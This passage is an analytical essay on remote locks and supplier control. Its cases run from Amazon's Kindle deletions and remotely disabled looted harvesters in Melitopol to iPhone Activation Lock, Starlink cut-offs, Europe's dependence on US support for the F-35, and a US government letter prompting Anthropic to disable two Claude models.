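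The other incident comes from a single reader, who wrote in *When Amazon Just Wipes Your Entire Device Ebook Library* that hundreds of downloaded books had vanished from his phone. Amazon's support staff could not explain it. Some documents he had not bought from Amazon disappeared too, which suggests a faulty update more than a decision to take back particular books. Customers can't easily tell a fault from a deliberate deletion, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether Amazon has kept its promise.

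Amazon also changed its terms. Under those in the *Kindle Keyboard User Manual*, for a later model, customers can still view a book an unlimited number of times, but the clause no longer mentions a right to keep a "permanent copy", the wording on which Gawronski and Bruguier had based their contract claim. The clause also adds that content is "licensed, not sold", though the 2009 terms had already described the books as licensed. EFF had asked Amazon to state that it sells books outright.

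According to ConductAtlas, the phrase "licensed, not sold" also appears in a copy of Amazon's *Kindle Store Terms of Use* captured on 23 September 2026. These terms give Amazon a better answer to a customer who claims to own a book, but they will not prevent another backlash if customers don't read them.

In 2025, Amazon made it harder for customers to keep their own copies of the books they bought. Customers had been able to download a purchased book from Amazon's website to a computer and move it to a Kindle by USB cable. Amazon ended this option on 26 February, after showing a notice on the download page for a few weeks, according to Consumer Action Taskforce's *Amazon Kindle removes download feature of purchased books*. The option was already unavailable for the newest Kindles. Android Authority's *Amazon is taking away a Kindle tool that pirates loved* (2025) suggested that Amazon wanted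 to stop piracy, because people could strip the copy protection from the downloaded files.

The announcement caused alarm online, and Groezinger (2025), in *5 Things to Know About Amazon Removing Download and Transfer*, complained that some people were turning the issue into something it was not. Amazon was ending a way to download books, not deleting books that customers already had. But the change does make it harder for customers to avoid a future deletion. In 2009, the deletion command reached a Kindle when its wireless connection came on. Owners could once keep a Kindle offline and load new purchases by cable. Now the simplest way to get a new book is to connect the Kindle to Amazon, which also lets it receive any command to delete an old one.

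## Does locking looted or stolen machines deny them to the thief?

Amazon's customers had paid for their books, so they could complain, sue and win compensation. A looter can't, and few people object if a supplier disables what he took. But he has the machine and plenty of time to try to unlock it. In spring 2022, Russian troops reportedly took nearly $5 million of farm machinery from a dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, and found that somebody had locked it remotely. The evidence for the lock in this well-known case is thin. Phone theft and the Starlink satellite network provide better evidence of what happens when a supplier disables something in hostile hands.

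### The Melitopol machines

*Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN, 1 May 2022) reports that Russian troops emptied the Agrotek dealership, which sold John Deere equipment. A contact in Melitopol, unnamed for safety, said the soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, then everything else over the next few weeks, 27 machines in all. Rival groups of troops took part, some coming in the morning and others in the evening. Camera footage showed a white "Z", the mark of the invading forces, painted on one of the flat-bed trucks.

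Some of the machines went only as far as a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where GPS tracked them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. The harvesters were worth $300,000 each, but the contact said that when the looters got them there, they "could not even turn them on".

The machines then sat at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The contact believed the looters had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. The contact added that the looters would make some money even if they had to sell the harvesters for parts.

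### One contact and many retellings

There is good evidence that troops were looting farm equipment in the area. Three days before CNN's report, Ukraine's ombudsman described a convoy with disguised number plates taking farm machinery and grain from Melitopol to Crimea (*Russia is massively robbing farmers in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine*, 2022). DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reported that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had also posted about its losses on Facebook several times. A video that accompanied some coverage is weaker evidence. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) presented it as showing some of the stolen machinery, but according to its Ukrainian caption, the machines came from the Donetsk region, and some were combines made by Claas, a competitor of John Deere.

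The account of the lock comes almost entirely from CNN's contact. CNN opens by saying that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but the contact said this only of the harvesters that reached Chechnya. CNN does not say whether anyone locked the machines in the nearby village. A seeder is normally towed and has no engine to disable. It is also unclear how a contact in Melitopol knew what happened when the looters tried to start a harvester 700 miles away. The tracking system might have shown that the engines were off, but not why.

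Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was among the stolen goods, may be a second source. DW reported that the company said in a comment on Agrotek's posts that the machines had been locked remotely. The comment would be fairly strong support if Väderstad learned this from the dealer, but the company could have been repeating the news. DW did not give the date of the comment, or say which machines Väderstad meant or who had locked them.

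Journalists disagreed about who disabled the stolen machines. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade publication, credited the dealership. Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the manufacturer, as did Cory Doctorow's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* (Pluralistic, 2022), which also warned that anyone could do the same to farmers. Telishevska's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* credited the owners. All four drew on CNN, which had not identified anyone, so their answers are probably guesses.

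The Drive (2022) asked John Deere about the gap but had no answer when it published. DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) also got no explanation from the major equipment makers. Neither John Deere nor Agrotek appears to have explained the lock since, and what happened to the machines seems to be unknown. Foreign buyers would have more reason to worry if John Deere, an American manufacturer, disabled equipment in a war zone than if the local dealer locked the machines to protect its own stock.

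A later case from Chechnya is no easier to verify. Ramzan Kadyrov, the Chechen leader, accused Elon Musk of remotely disabling a Tesla Cybertruck that Kadyrov had fitted with a machine gun. TRT World's *Chechen leader Kadyrov calls Musk ‘unmanly’ for unplugging his Cybertruck* reported that the vehicle had to be towed away. Kadyrov claimed that Musk had given him the truck, which Musk denied. The only evidence of a remote shutdown is Kadyrov's word, and a breakdown would have looked much the same.

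### How someone could have locked a harvester

A John Deere machine can carry a telematics unit, a terminal with a SIM card that sends data over the mobile network to the company's servers. John Deere's *JDLink™ Subscription Terms & Conditions* (2020) allow dealers to use this connection to diagnose faults, service the machine and update its components' software, and the company advertises that dealers can send updates remotely. On newer harvesters, small computers called electronic control units run many functions that used to be mechanical, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit over John Deere's repair restrictions.

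The rest is inference. Somebody with a dealer's or the manufacturer's access probably sent a command through the telematics unit, and the engine's control unit then kept the engine from starting. John Deere describes these services as a way to diagnose, repair and update machines, and does not mention locking them. But the design is common. Bobcat, which makes small loaders and excavators, openly sells a remote engine lock. Lawn & Landscape's *Bobcat launches new Machine IQ telematics enhancements* describes how an owner who suspects a theft can find the machine in an app and disable the engine. The owner can do this without going through the dealer.

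*Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) attributes the lock to another feature, VIN-locking, but cites no source for this. With VIN-locking, only authorised technicians have the codes needed to work on a machine's internal network. This controls repairs and would not, on its own, stop a harvester that was running normally. It could have made the lock harder to remove, because the looters' consultants would have needed the codes or a way around them.

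The tracking is the best evidence that a remote command was possible. A machine can find its position by GPS, but it needs a mobile connection to report it. If someone did track the harvesters to Zakhan Yurt, their telematics units were still online in Chechnya and could probably have received a command. John Deere's *ISG Telematic Subscription (JDLink™)* (2018) covered both Ukraine and Russia, so a connection on the Russian side of the border is plausible.

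The looters seem to have discovered the lock only on arrival. Loading a harvester onto a truck usually means driving it up a ramp, which suggests that the engines still worked in Melitopol and that the lock command was sent later. If so, the looters could perhaps have prevented the lock by removing the telematics units or their antennas before leaving. Like the thief who keeps a stolen machine offline for 30 days, they had a reason to cut the connection, but they may not have known that the machines could be locked.

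John Deere may also cut off its telematics service if someone uses it on a stolen device. Doing so would have been a mistake in this case, because the owner could no longer have located the machines or sent them a command.

### Phones that thieves cannot set up again

Phones stolen during the war also ended up in Chechnya. In September 2022, people from occupied Mariupol traced theirs to an electronics shop in Grozny, according to OC Media's *Chechen units accused of looting in Russian border region*. One shop and one dealership are too few to support a general conclusion, but phone theft is common enough that police figures can give some idea of whether locks deter thieves.

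Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. If the owner has turned on Find My iPhone, nobody can erase the phone and set it up again without the owner's password. A thief can't avoid the lock by keeping the phone offline, because a wiped phone won't work until it connects to Apple's servers and they approve the new set-up.

In February 2015, officials from New York, San Francisco and London announced what had happened in the first twelve months:

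| City | What officials counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| New York | iPhone thefts | down 25% |
| San Francisco | iPhone thefts | down 40% |
| London | Smartphone thefts | down about 50% |

These falls are large, but they don't prove the lock caused them. The officials compared one year with the year before, and police campaigns or a general decline in street crime could account for part of the difference. The officials were also pressing phone makers to fit kill switches, so they had an interest in the result. London's figure includes other makes of phone, so it is a poor measure of the effect of Apple's lock.

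A comparison between brands is more persuasive. Figures published by New York's attorney general in 2014 showed thefts of Samsung phones, which did not yet have an equivalent lock, rising in the same cities where iPhone thefts were falling. A general decline in crime would not explain this difference. The pattern suggests that some thieves had switched to phones they could still resell. If so, the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting thefts to owners of other phones. Changes in which phones people carried may also have affected the figures.

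Thieves have since found other ways to make money from locked phones. Some send the owner a message that appears to come from Apple and asks for the password. Others sell the phones for parts. In October 2025, London's Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in a year. Apple extended Activation Lock to some iPhone parts in 2024, so repairers can't properly set up a part from a locked phone in another phone. This makes dismantling stolen phones less profitable, but repairers can still use parts that the phone doesn't check.

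### Starlink terminals in Russian hands

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, does not operate in Russia, but Russian forces obtained terminals through intermediaries and used them in occupied parts of Ukraine. By early 2026 they were also mounting terminals on drones. SpaceX could not end service near the front without cutting off the Ukrainian troops who relied on it there, so it had to distinguish between identical terminals a few miles apart.

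In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry had Ukrainian users register their Starlink terminals, and SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals in Ukraine. The company no longer had to work out which terminals the Russians held, but Ukrainian users had to prove that theirs were legitimate or lose their connection.

Ukrainian officials said Russian units lost contact with their commanders and halted assaults in some places. They had reason to exaggerate, but Russian military bloggers also complained about the loss. AFP calculated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days in mid-February. The institute thought Ukrainian forces had probably taken advantage of the Starlink cut-off. The Russian authorities were restricting Telegram, a messaging app their own soldiers used, at around the same time,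 so it is hard to say how much of the disruption the cut-off caused.

The cut-off also disconnected some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time. Volunteers and soldiers had bought many of the army's terminals privately, so there was no complete list beforehand, and SpaceX and the ministry had to collect ownership information during the war. Apple had avoided this problem because its phones record the owner's account during setup.

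Russian forces soon looked for ways to get their terminals onto the list. Ukrainian authorities warned that Russians were offering people money to register terminals for them and pressing the families of prisoners of war to do the same. A terminal registered this way would look Ukrainian to SpaceX until someone noticed where it was or how its holder was using it.

Even so, this was probably the most effective of the three measures, because the Russians wanted the connection and the terminal is of little use without it. The consultants near Grozny could work on a harvester that contained everything it needed to run, but a soldier who takes a Starlink terminal apart still can't make SpaceX's satellites serve it. A hosted AI model is like the terminal, since a customer who has been cut off has nothing to repair. Stolen model weights are more like the harvester, because the thief has the model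 itself.

### What the looter still gains

Suppose a looter could sell a working harvester for its full value of $300,000, or its parts for $100,000. The parts figure is illustrative, since nobody has published what the Melitopol machines sold for. A lock he can't remove reduces his gain from $300,000 to $100,000, but the dealer loses $300,000 whether or not the lock works.

The lock also gives the looter a reason to pay for a bypass, in this example up to $200,000 for a single harvester. If the same method works on every machine of that type, he can spread the cost over all of them. DW reported that some experts thought the machines' software could be hacked, and American farmers were already using Ukrainian-made versions of John Deere's software to get around repair restrictions. The lock therefore may not have held. Thieves who removed a similar restriction from stolen model weights would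 benefit even more, because they could copy the altered file at almost no cost.

A lock that only delays the thief can still help the victim. The FTC notes that farmers use combines only at harvest. The troops took these combines in the spring, so a lock that lasted until autumn would have kept the machines out of that year's harvest. But John Deere expects a combine to last 17 years on average, so a looter who gets one running a year late can still use it for most of its working life. A few weeks' delay matters far more with a battlefield radio link, since an army may lose ground while it looks for a replacement.

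It is harder to prevent thieves from dismantling a machine for parts. A repairer has to use John Deere's software to "pair" some new electronic parts with a machine, so a control unit from a locked harvester may be useless in another one, but tyres and axles don't need pairing. DTN remarked that dealers rarely had any equipment in stock in early 2022, which would have made spare parts more valuable too.

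Making repairs easier for honest owners may weaken this protection. In a settlement with the FTC, John Deere agreed that for ten years it would give American farmers and independent repairers the same software capabilities as its dealers, including pairing. Those tools could also help someone install stolen electronics. The company could reduce this risk by checking whether a part came from a machine reported stolen, as Apple does with some phone parts.

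Some thieves want only one component. *After the freezer hacks* (Morrison, 2026) reports a renewed rise in thefts of GPS equipment from farms. These units are valuable and much easier to carry away than a tractor, and locking the tractor's engine does not protect them.

John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, defended remote tracking and disabling in *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* because they give owners some hope of recovering stolen equipment. That is reasonable in Ohio, where an owner can give the location to the police. The people who tracked the Melitopol harvesters knew which village they were in, but couldn't expect the local police to recover them, because the police answered to the same government as the army that had taken them.

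A lock can prevent a theft only if the thief knows about it beforehand and cares that it makes the machine less valuable. Phone thieves had months to learn that iPhones had become harder to sell, and some seem to have stolen other phones instead. The soldiers in Melitopol took all 27 machines, either because they did not know about the lock or because the parts were worth the cost of transport.

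## Can the United States disable the F-35s it has sold to Europe?

Somebody apparently locked the Melitopol harvesters after looters had taken them, whereas some European governments worry that an ally could stop them from using fighter jets they have paid for. Many of them rely on the F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin. There is no public evidence that the United States can shut the jet down with a remote command. But it could withdraw its support, and a foreign fleet would then lose much of its value in a war even while it could still fly.

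### The rumour and the denials

In early March 2025, the Trump administration paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. European buyers of American weapons wondered whether Washington might treat them the same way. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, spoke of a possible "kill switch" in the F-35. News outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain also raised the idea, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, told the newspaper Bild that Germany might consider cancelling its order if the United States restricted its F-35s as it had Ukraine's F-16s (The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025)).

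Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, told a Belgian newspaper on 5 March that he had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence ministry went further on 7 March, saying that nobody could block its F-35s by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland did not need anyone's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. According to a press article on Lockheed Martin's website, the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that manages the programme for all users, said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch."

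About a week earlier, the office had given TWZ a less direct answer when asked how the United States could disconnect a country from the programme. It offered assurances about partnership and support but did not describe any procedure.

None of these denials came with technical evidence, and everyone who issued one had an interest in reassuring the public. Belgium and Switzerland had ordered the jet, and the Joint Program Office runs the programme. Lockheed Martin responded on 8 March by referring journalists to the Belgian and Swiss statements. Neither country is known to have access to the jet's source code, so they probably could not check their claims.

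The F-35 has more than 8 million lines of code, and an outsider can't rule out a hidden command to disable the jet somewhere in them. But American squadrons fly the same jet, and an enemy who discovered such a command might use it against them. The United States also has little need for one, because its customers depend on the United States in many other ways.

### What a foreign F-35 needs from the United States

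A country that buys an F-35 does not get the right to maintain all of it. Lockheed Martin and, to a lesser extent, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney have kept key rights to the technical data, so they can limit work outside approved facilities. Many electronic components come sealed because of export controls, and customers must send them back to designated facilities for repair. According to TWZ, nobody in the customer's own country knows how to repair them.

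Countries that manufacture new F-35 parts deliver them to a shared pool, and the programme ships them to whichever operator needs them, as The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) explains. Some of these parts come from Europe, and European factories do the final assembly of some jets and engines. But those factories rely on American components, and many parts come only from the United States.

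A computer network called ALIS coordinates these deliveries, and the programme is gradually replacing it with a newer network, ODIN. Technicians use the network to see each jet's condition and the repairs it needs. It also carries the data a jet loads before a mission and collects during it. A country that lost access would therefore lose its system for ordering parts and its normal way of preparing a jet for combat.

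Several countries have set up firewalls to keep some sensitive data out of the shared network. The firewalls protect a country's secrets but don't give it an independent source of parts or updates. TWZ has warned that a cyber-attacker could use ALIS or ODIN to spread false information or disrupt some operations. Nobody has shown that the United States could ground a customer's jets this way, and TWZ notes that doing so would breach the contract and could endanger the rest of the F-35 fleet.

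The most important information that passes through the network is the mission data files, which describe the radars, missiles and other threats a jet may meet. An F-35 compares what its sensors pick up with these descriptions so that it can identify threats while giving off as few signals as possible. It also uses the files to plot the route on which enemy radar is least likely to detect it, which pilots call the "blue line".

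These files need regular updating. After a flight, the ground crew downloads what the sensors recorded, and specialists use it to revise the descriptions of threats. They then test a new file and send it out for the jets to load. Bill Sweetman, a journalist and former industry executive quoted by The Aviationist, says updates become "rapid and frequent" during a conflict. He points to a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where a team of 90 serves Australia, Canada and Britain.

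Foreign air forces take part in this work. The US Air Force announced in December 2022 that Italy's air force had produced its first mission data file for its own jets. But the programming takes place in American facilities, under American policy. The US Air Force unit that supports foreign customers lists eleven countries, including Britain, Norway, Italy, Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Belgium, and says they pay the full cost.

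The same unit states that these countries may not test independently outside the continental United States. American security rules also require US citizens to perform certain functions, to protect sensitive technology. A customer could write a new file at home but could not test it there without breaking the rules. Britain tried to avoid this dependence by asking for its own reprogramming laboratory. According to Sweetman, it renewed the request in 2006 and the United States refused in 2009.

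### What would stop working first

If the United States cut off a country's F-35s, the jets would probably still start the next morning. The Aviationist notes that neither of the jet's logistics systems, ALIS and ODIN, connects to its operational controls. There is also no public sign that the F-35 needs regularly renewed permission to fly. A cutoff would mean withdrawing support, and its effects would build up over time.

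The F-35's dependence on American parts, repairs and data is well documented, but how quickly a fleet would decline without them can only be estimated. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects the jets to be "quickly" hobbled. She told Breaking Defense, in *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’*, that F-35s without updates could fly but would be much more likely to be shot down, and that they would be hard to keep flying for long without American maintainers and parts. Winslow Wheeler, who worked on defence in Congress for three decades, told Dazio and Copp (2025), in *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim*, that delayed updates could make a whole fleet inoperable. The Aviationist is more cautious and compares the jet to a phone that still makes calls but gradually falls behind.

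These estimates are easier to reconcile if one considers how the jet is being used. An F-35 with an old mission data file could still patrol its own country's airspace in peacetime, but it would be in much more danger over enemy territory, where air defences might have moved or changed since the last update. In a war, the loss of mission data updates would probably be the first serious problem, because the data goes out of date fastest. In peacetime, a shortage of parts might matter sooner.

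Owners could delay the effects of a parts shortage by using their stocks and by stripping some jets to repair others, but nobody has published an estimate of that delay in weeks or months. Even with full support, the American fleet has little slack. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 88 F-35* (2026) cites US Government Accountability Office figures showing that in 2025, 44 per cent of American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions and 25 per cent could perform all of them. RealClearDefense's *It's Time to Call It on the F-35* (2026) gives the 25 per cent figure for the F-35A, the air force version, alone. At those rates, a fleet of 35 jets, the number Germany has ordered, would have about 15 ready for at least one mission and 9 ready for all of them. A newer fleet might do better, but the number of ready jets would start to fall as soon as parts ran short.

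A developer that stopped updating a downloaded AI model would do less damage to the customer than the United States could do to an air force by withdrawing support for its F-35s. The model's weights do not wear out, so a customer with working hardware can run it as well in a year's time as on the day of the download. The model would fall behind mainly in tasks where the world changes, such as recognising new kinds of cyber-attack, and a customer that needed it for such tasks could be an exception.

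### Turkey's exclusion and Israel's exception

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, with the support of other partners, mainly because Turkey had bought S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. It blocked delivery of jets, parts and equipment that Turkey had already paid for. Turkish companies, which had been major suppliers to the programme for years, were removed from it too.

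Turkey's exclusion shows that the United States will shut out a NATO ally, even one that has paid and that makes parts for the other buyers' jets. It provides little evidence of how long a fleet would last without support, because Turkey had no F-35s in service at home at the time. The United States also had a specific grievance that other partners shared, and it might not get the same backing if it tried to exclude a European country over trade or territory.

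Exclusion from the F-35 programme gave Turkey a reason to build an alternative, and it has since worked on its own stealth fighter, Kaan, which first flew in 2024. TWZ reported in 2025 that Turkey was also still negotiating with Washington about returning to the programme.

Israel negotiated much more freedom than any other customer. It can operate its version, the F-35I, outside ALIS and ODIN, install software developed in Israel and carry out the most extensive maintenance itself. It also has its own test aircraft. These rights address most of the dependencies that worry Europeans. Israel still needs spare parts from abroad, though TWZ says it appears to have some additional access to them.

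Israel's arrangement shows that the American restrictions are partly a matter of policy. The jet can work without being tied to the shared network, and the United States could offer other countries similar terms. But Britain's failure to get even its own laboratory suggests that close allies can't count on such terms. A country would also need the engineers and money to use these rights.

### The Dutch claim that an owner can "jailbreak" the jet

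In February 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said on a podcast from the radio station BNR that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", and added that he should never say so. To jailbreak a device is to remove its manufacturer's software restrictions. *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Tuinman gave no details of how this would work.

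Tuinman was talking about what a country could do if it wanted to upgrade its jets without American help. He did not say that the Dutch had found a kill switch or a way to defeat one. He also said that the F-35 would still be better than other fighters if the updates stopped. The Netherlands has no other type of fighter, so he had good reason to reassure the public.

Outsiders cannot tell whether he was right. The Aviationist thought he might have been passing on untested speculation. Britain and Israel come closest to having access to the source code, and the United States reportedly offered Japan some access in 2019, but the Netherlands is not known to have any. Dutch engineers would have to alter a very large and well-protected program without its developers' expertise. The risk would also be greater than with a phone, because a mistake could kill the pilot.

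Even if the Dutch managed to install their own software, they would still need someone to supply threat data, repair sealed components and make the parts that come only from the United States. Trevithick points out that altering the software could provoke Washington to cut off parts, if it had not already done so, and that Lockheed Martin might sue. The programme might also exclude the altered jets from later upgrades, which would leave them unable to take new weapons or sensors.

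Bypassing the software restrictions on an F-35 would leave most of its dependence on the United States in place. The looters' consultants in Chechnya had a simpler task, because a harvester would work without outside support once they removed the lock.

### Dependence beyond the jet, in both directions

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, accepted in March 2025 that F-35 customers depend on the United States. But he argued that if Europe's armed forces also rely on Americans to find targets, provide long-range communications, watch enemy territory from space and supply munitions, then mission data and ALIS are not "your main problem". A European country that replaced its F-35s could still be unable to fight the war it had planned for without this American support.

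Germany, for example, bought the F-35 largely to carry American nuclear bombs under NATO's sharing arrangements. The United States keeps custody of these bombs and would release them only shortly before an approved use. Bronk said Germany would depend entirely on the United States for this mission whatever aircraft it flew.

Events in Ukraine in November 2026 supported his argument. Ukrainian officials said that Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink, had stopped working properly on fast-moving drones. HotNews.ro's *Ultima criză din Ucraina dezvăluie dependența Kievului și a Europei*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Ukraine also received no warning of ballistic missile attacks on two consecutive nights, and that Europe has no equivalent of the American satellites that provide such warnings. *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX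 denied changing Ukraine's access. The cause remained unclear, but the disruption revived talk among America's allies of a kill switch.

Bronk's argument is a good reason not to treat the F-35 as a unique danger, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because a country that wants to depend less on the United States has to begin somewhere. He did not rule out reducing that dependence. He estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35, and called for an honest audit of what it lacked.

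The United States also depends on Europe. Greg Bagwell, a former senior Royal Air Force officer, pointed out that BAE Systems, a British company that makes parts of the F-35, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and only 26 per cent in Britain. He called the dependence "a two way street", although his figures also show how much BAE stands to lose in a dispute with Washington. Even the Pentagon has feared the control that one of its suppliers, Anthropic, has over AI models.

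European parts makers have limited leverage because a factory that stopped deliveries to the shared pool would cause shortages for every operator, including its own country's air force. The Aviationist says this is why several governments resisted calls to withhold F-35 parts from Israel. The United States has more control over the programme and can exclude a single country, as it did with Turkey.

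Washington has more to fear from losing future sales. If it disabled one ally's jets, every other customer would have to consider whether it might be next. The Aviationist argues that this could permanently damage American arms exports and weaken Europe's air defences, when the United States wants Europe to do more to defend itself. These risks make a deliberate cut-off less likely, but a government may accept them in a serious dispute.

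### What the buyers did

As of December 2026, no government appears to have cancelled a signed F-35 order because of American control. Some delayed decisions or chose other aircraft, while others bought more. Complaints about the programme predate the rumour. Citing Pentagon documents, Insinna (2019) reported in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* that two countries had threatened to leave.

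Portugal stated the concern about American control most plainly. On 13 March 2025, its defence minister, Nuno Melo, said that the United States might limit the "use, maintenance, components" of the aircraft. Portugal had not ordered any F-35s and was still considering how to replace its older F-16s, so Melo could say this at much less risk than a minister whose country had already signed a contract and was training pilots.

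Germany kept its F-35 order. On 17 March 2025, a labour representative at Airbus, which helps make the competing Eurofighter, called on Berlin to cancel it, though he had an interest in protecting jobs. Germany received its first jet in Texas on 18 September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany receives first F-35 fighter jet in US* (2026). The first eight jets will stay in the United States for pilot training, and Germany does not expect any at home until late 2027.

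Germany may also buy more F-35s. In June 2026, Germany and France abandoned their joint project for a new European fighter. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, then confirmed that buying 15 more F-35s was an option, perhaps as a "bridge" to a later aircraft (Sprenger, *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*, 2026). He blamed the project's failure largely on a dispute with the French company Dassault over intellectual property and on differing military requirements.

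Belgium has probably ordered more F-35s. The United States did not name the customer for an export order of eleven jets, but *Wer bekommt die nächsten elf F-35?* (2026) identifies Belgium as the likely buyer because of the number of jets, the large share of the work in Italy and an earlier public promise by a European defence ministry. Norway and the Netherlands both voiced support for the programme in March 2025, at the height of the kill-switch rumour.

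Other European decisions were mixed, and the reasons that governments gave had little to do with a kill switch:

| Country | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Chose 12 F-35As in June 2025 | To join NATO's nuclear mission |
| Spain | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 | A preference for European fighters |
| Denmark | Announced 16 more in October 2025 | To strengthen its air force |
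| Switzerland | Decided in December 2025 to buy fewer than the planned 36 | The price had risen |
| Czech Republic | Confirmed its order in early 2026 | The prime minister kept the deal but wanted better terms |

Governments that rely on American protection have reason not to voice distrust of Washington, so the official reasons may understate the concern. TGRT Haber's *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin*, summarising a Japan Times report from November 2026, still lists Denmark and Portugal among the countries questioning the jet. Spain's preference for European aircraft may also reflect a wish to depend less on the United States, though the two motives are hard to separate.

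Worldwide demand for the F-35 has held up. More than 1,350 were in service by September 2026, and the US State Department had just approved a possible sale of 48 to Saudi Arabia, according to Voice of America's *Німеччина отримала нові американські винищувачі F-35*. No European fighter on sale has comparable stealth, and an air force that changes aircraft has to retrain its pilots and rebuild its maintenance operation. A business can usually change its AI supplier much faster, so demand for the F-35 is a poor guide to how many customers would leave an AI developer they no longer trusted.

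### Canada's long review

Canada has come closest to reducing its order because of its relations with Washington. It signed a contract for 88 jets in 2023. In March 2025, its new prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review while Trump was imposing tariffs and suggesting Canada should become an American state. The defence ministry said it was not cancelling the contract but had to do its "homework" in a changing environment. Canada had committed to paying for only 16 jets, so the other 72 were in doubt.

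The official explanation did not mention a kill switch. Delays, rising costs and jobs for Canadian industry also played a part. By November 2026, the programme's estimated cost had risen from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion, according to Báo Mới's *Canada cân nhắc thay 72 chiếc F-35A bằng tiêm kích Thụy Điển* (2026). But critics raised concerns about American control. Yvan Blondin, a retired lieutenant general, warned that a future US administration could restrict how Canada used its jets, according to Dagens PS's *Läckta dokument*.

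Canada's main alternative to the F-35 is the Gripen, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. *Канада пересматривает решение о покупке F-35 из-за ухудшения отношений с США* (European Pravda, 2026) cites a poll in which 72 per cent of Canadians supported buying the Gripen, either as a replacement for the F-35 or alongside it, and 13 per cent wanted the F-35 to remain the main fighter. The head of Canada's air force favours the F-35. The plans in a leaked air force paper from November 2026 also centred on the F-35 and did not mention the Gripen, though the paper was presented as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

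The US government has pressed Canada to complete the purchase. In January 2026, the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, said that NORAD, the two countries' joint air defence arrangement, might have to change if Canada did not buy the jets. The State Department later denied that this was a threat. In a paper published on 23 November, the Pentagon criticised the review and questioned whether Canada was a credible defence partner. It also argued that a second type of fighter would worsen the Canadian forces' shortage of personnel. That argument has some merit, but the pressure gives Canadians another reason to worry about depending on the United States.

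Canada took delivery of its first two F-35s on 22 October 2026 at an air base in Arizona. A week later, Defence Minister David McGuinty said the whole purchase was still under review, according to paNOW's *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). By late November, the government had paid for some parts for 14 more jets but had not ordered any Gripens or set a date for a decision.

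A Gripen would not depend on ALIS, ODIN or the American mission data laboratories, but Canada would still rely on American suppliers because the version on offer, the Gripen E, has a GE Aerospace engine.

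## What happens when a government orders a supplier to cut customers off?

If the United States stopped supporting a country's F-35s, that country's air force would still have the jets, some spare parts and the last set of threat data. A customer who loses access to a hosted service has nothing similar to fall back on. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter about two of its Claude models. That evening, Anthropic began disabling both models for customers worldwide.

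### Why governments go through the supplier

Ending a hosted service is the easiest way to stop a product, because every request goes to the supplier, which can check its own records to confirm that the service has stopped. The hard part is identifying which customers to cut off.

A government can make it illegal for a supplier to serve certain customers, but the supplier usually has to cut them off itself, because the government rarely has access to its machines. Sanctions require businesses under the sanctioning government's jurisdiction to stop most dealings with a named person, company or government unless they get a licence. Export controls require a supplier to get a licence before providing a particular product or technology to certain countries or people. In American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known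 as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in 2022 when it told the chip maker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China.

Using a hosted model is less obviously an export, because the customer sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model. The Commerce Department had advised businesses in earlier years that using software or computing power remotely generally did not count as exporting it.

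A supplier risks fines or prosecution if it keeps serving a forbidden customer, but it risks much less if it cuts off a permitted one, because its contract usually protects it. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for any resulting loss. Suppliers therefore have good reason to interpret a restriction broadly.

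### Adobe, the International Criminal Court and Nayara

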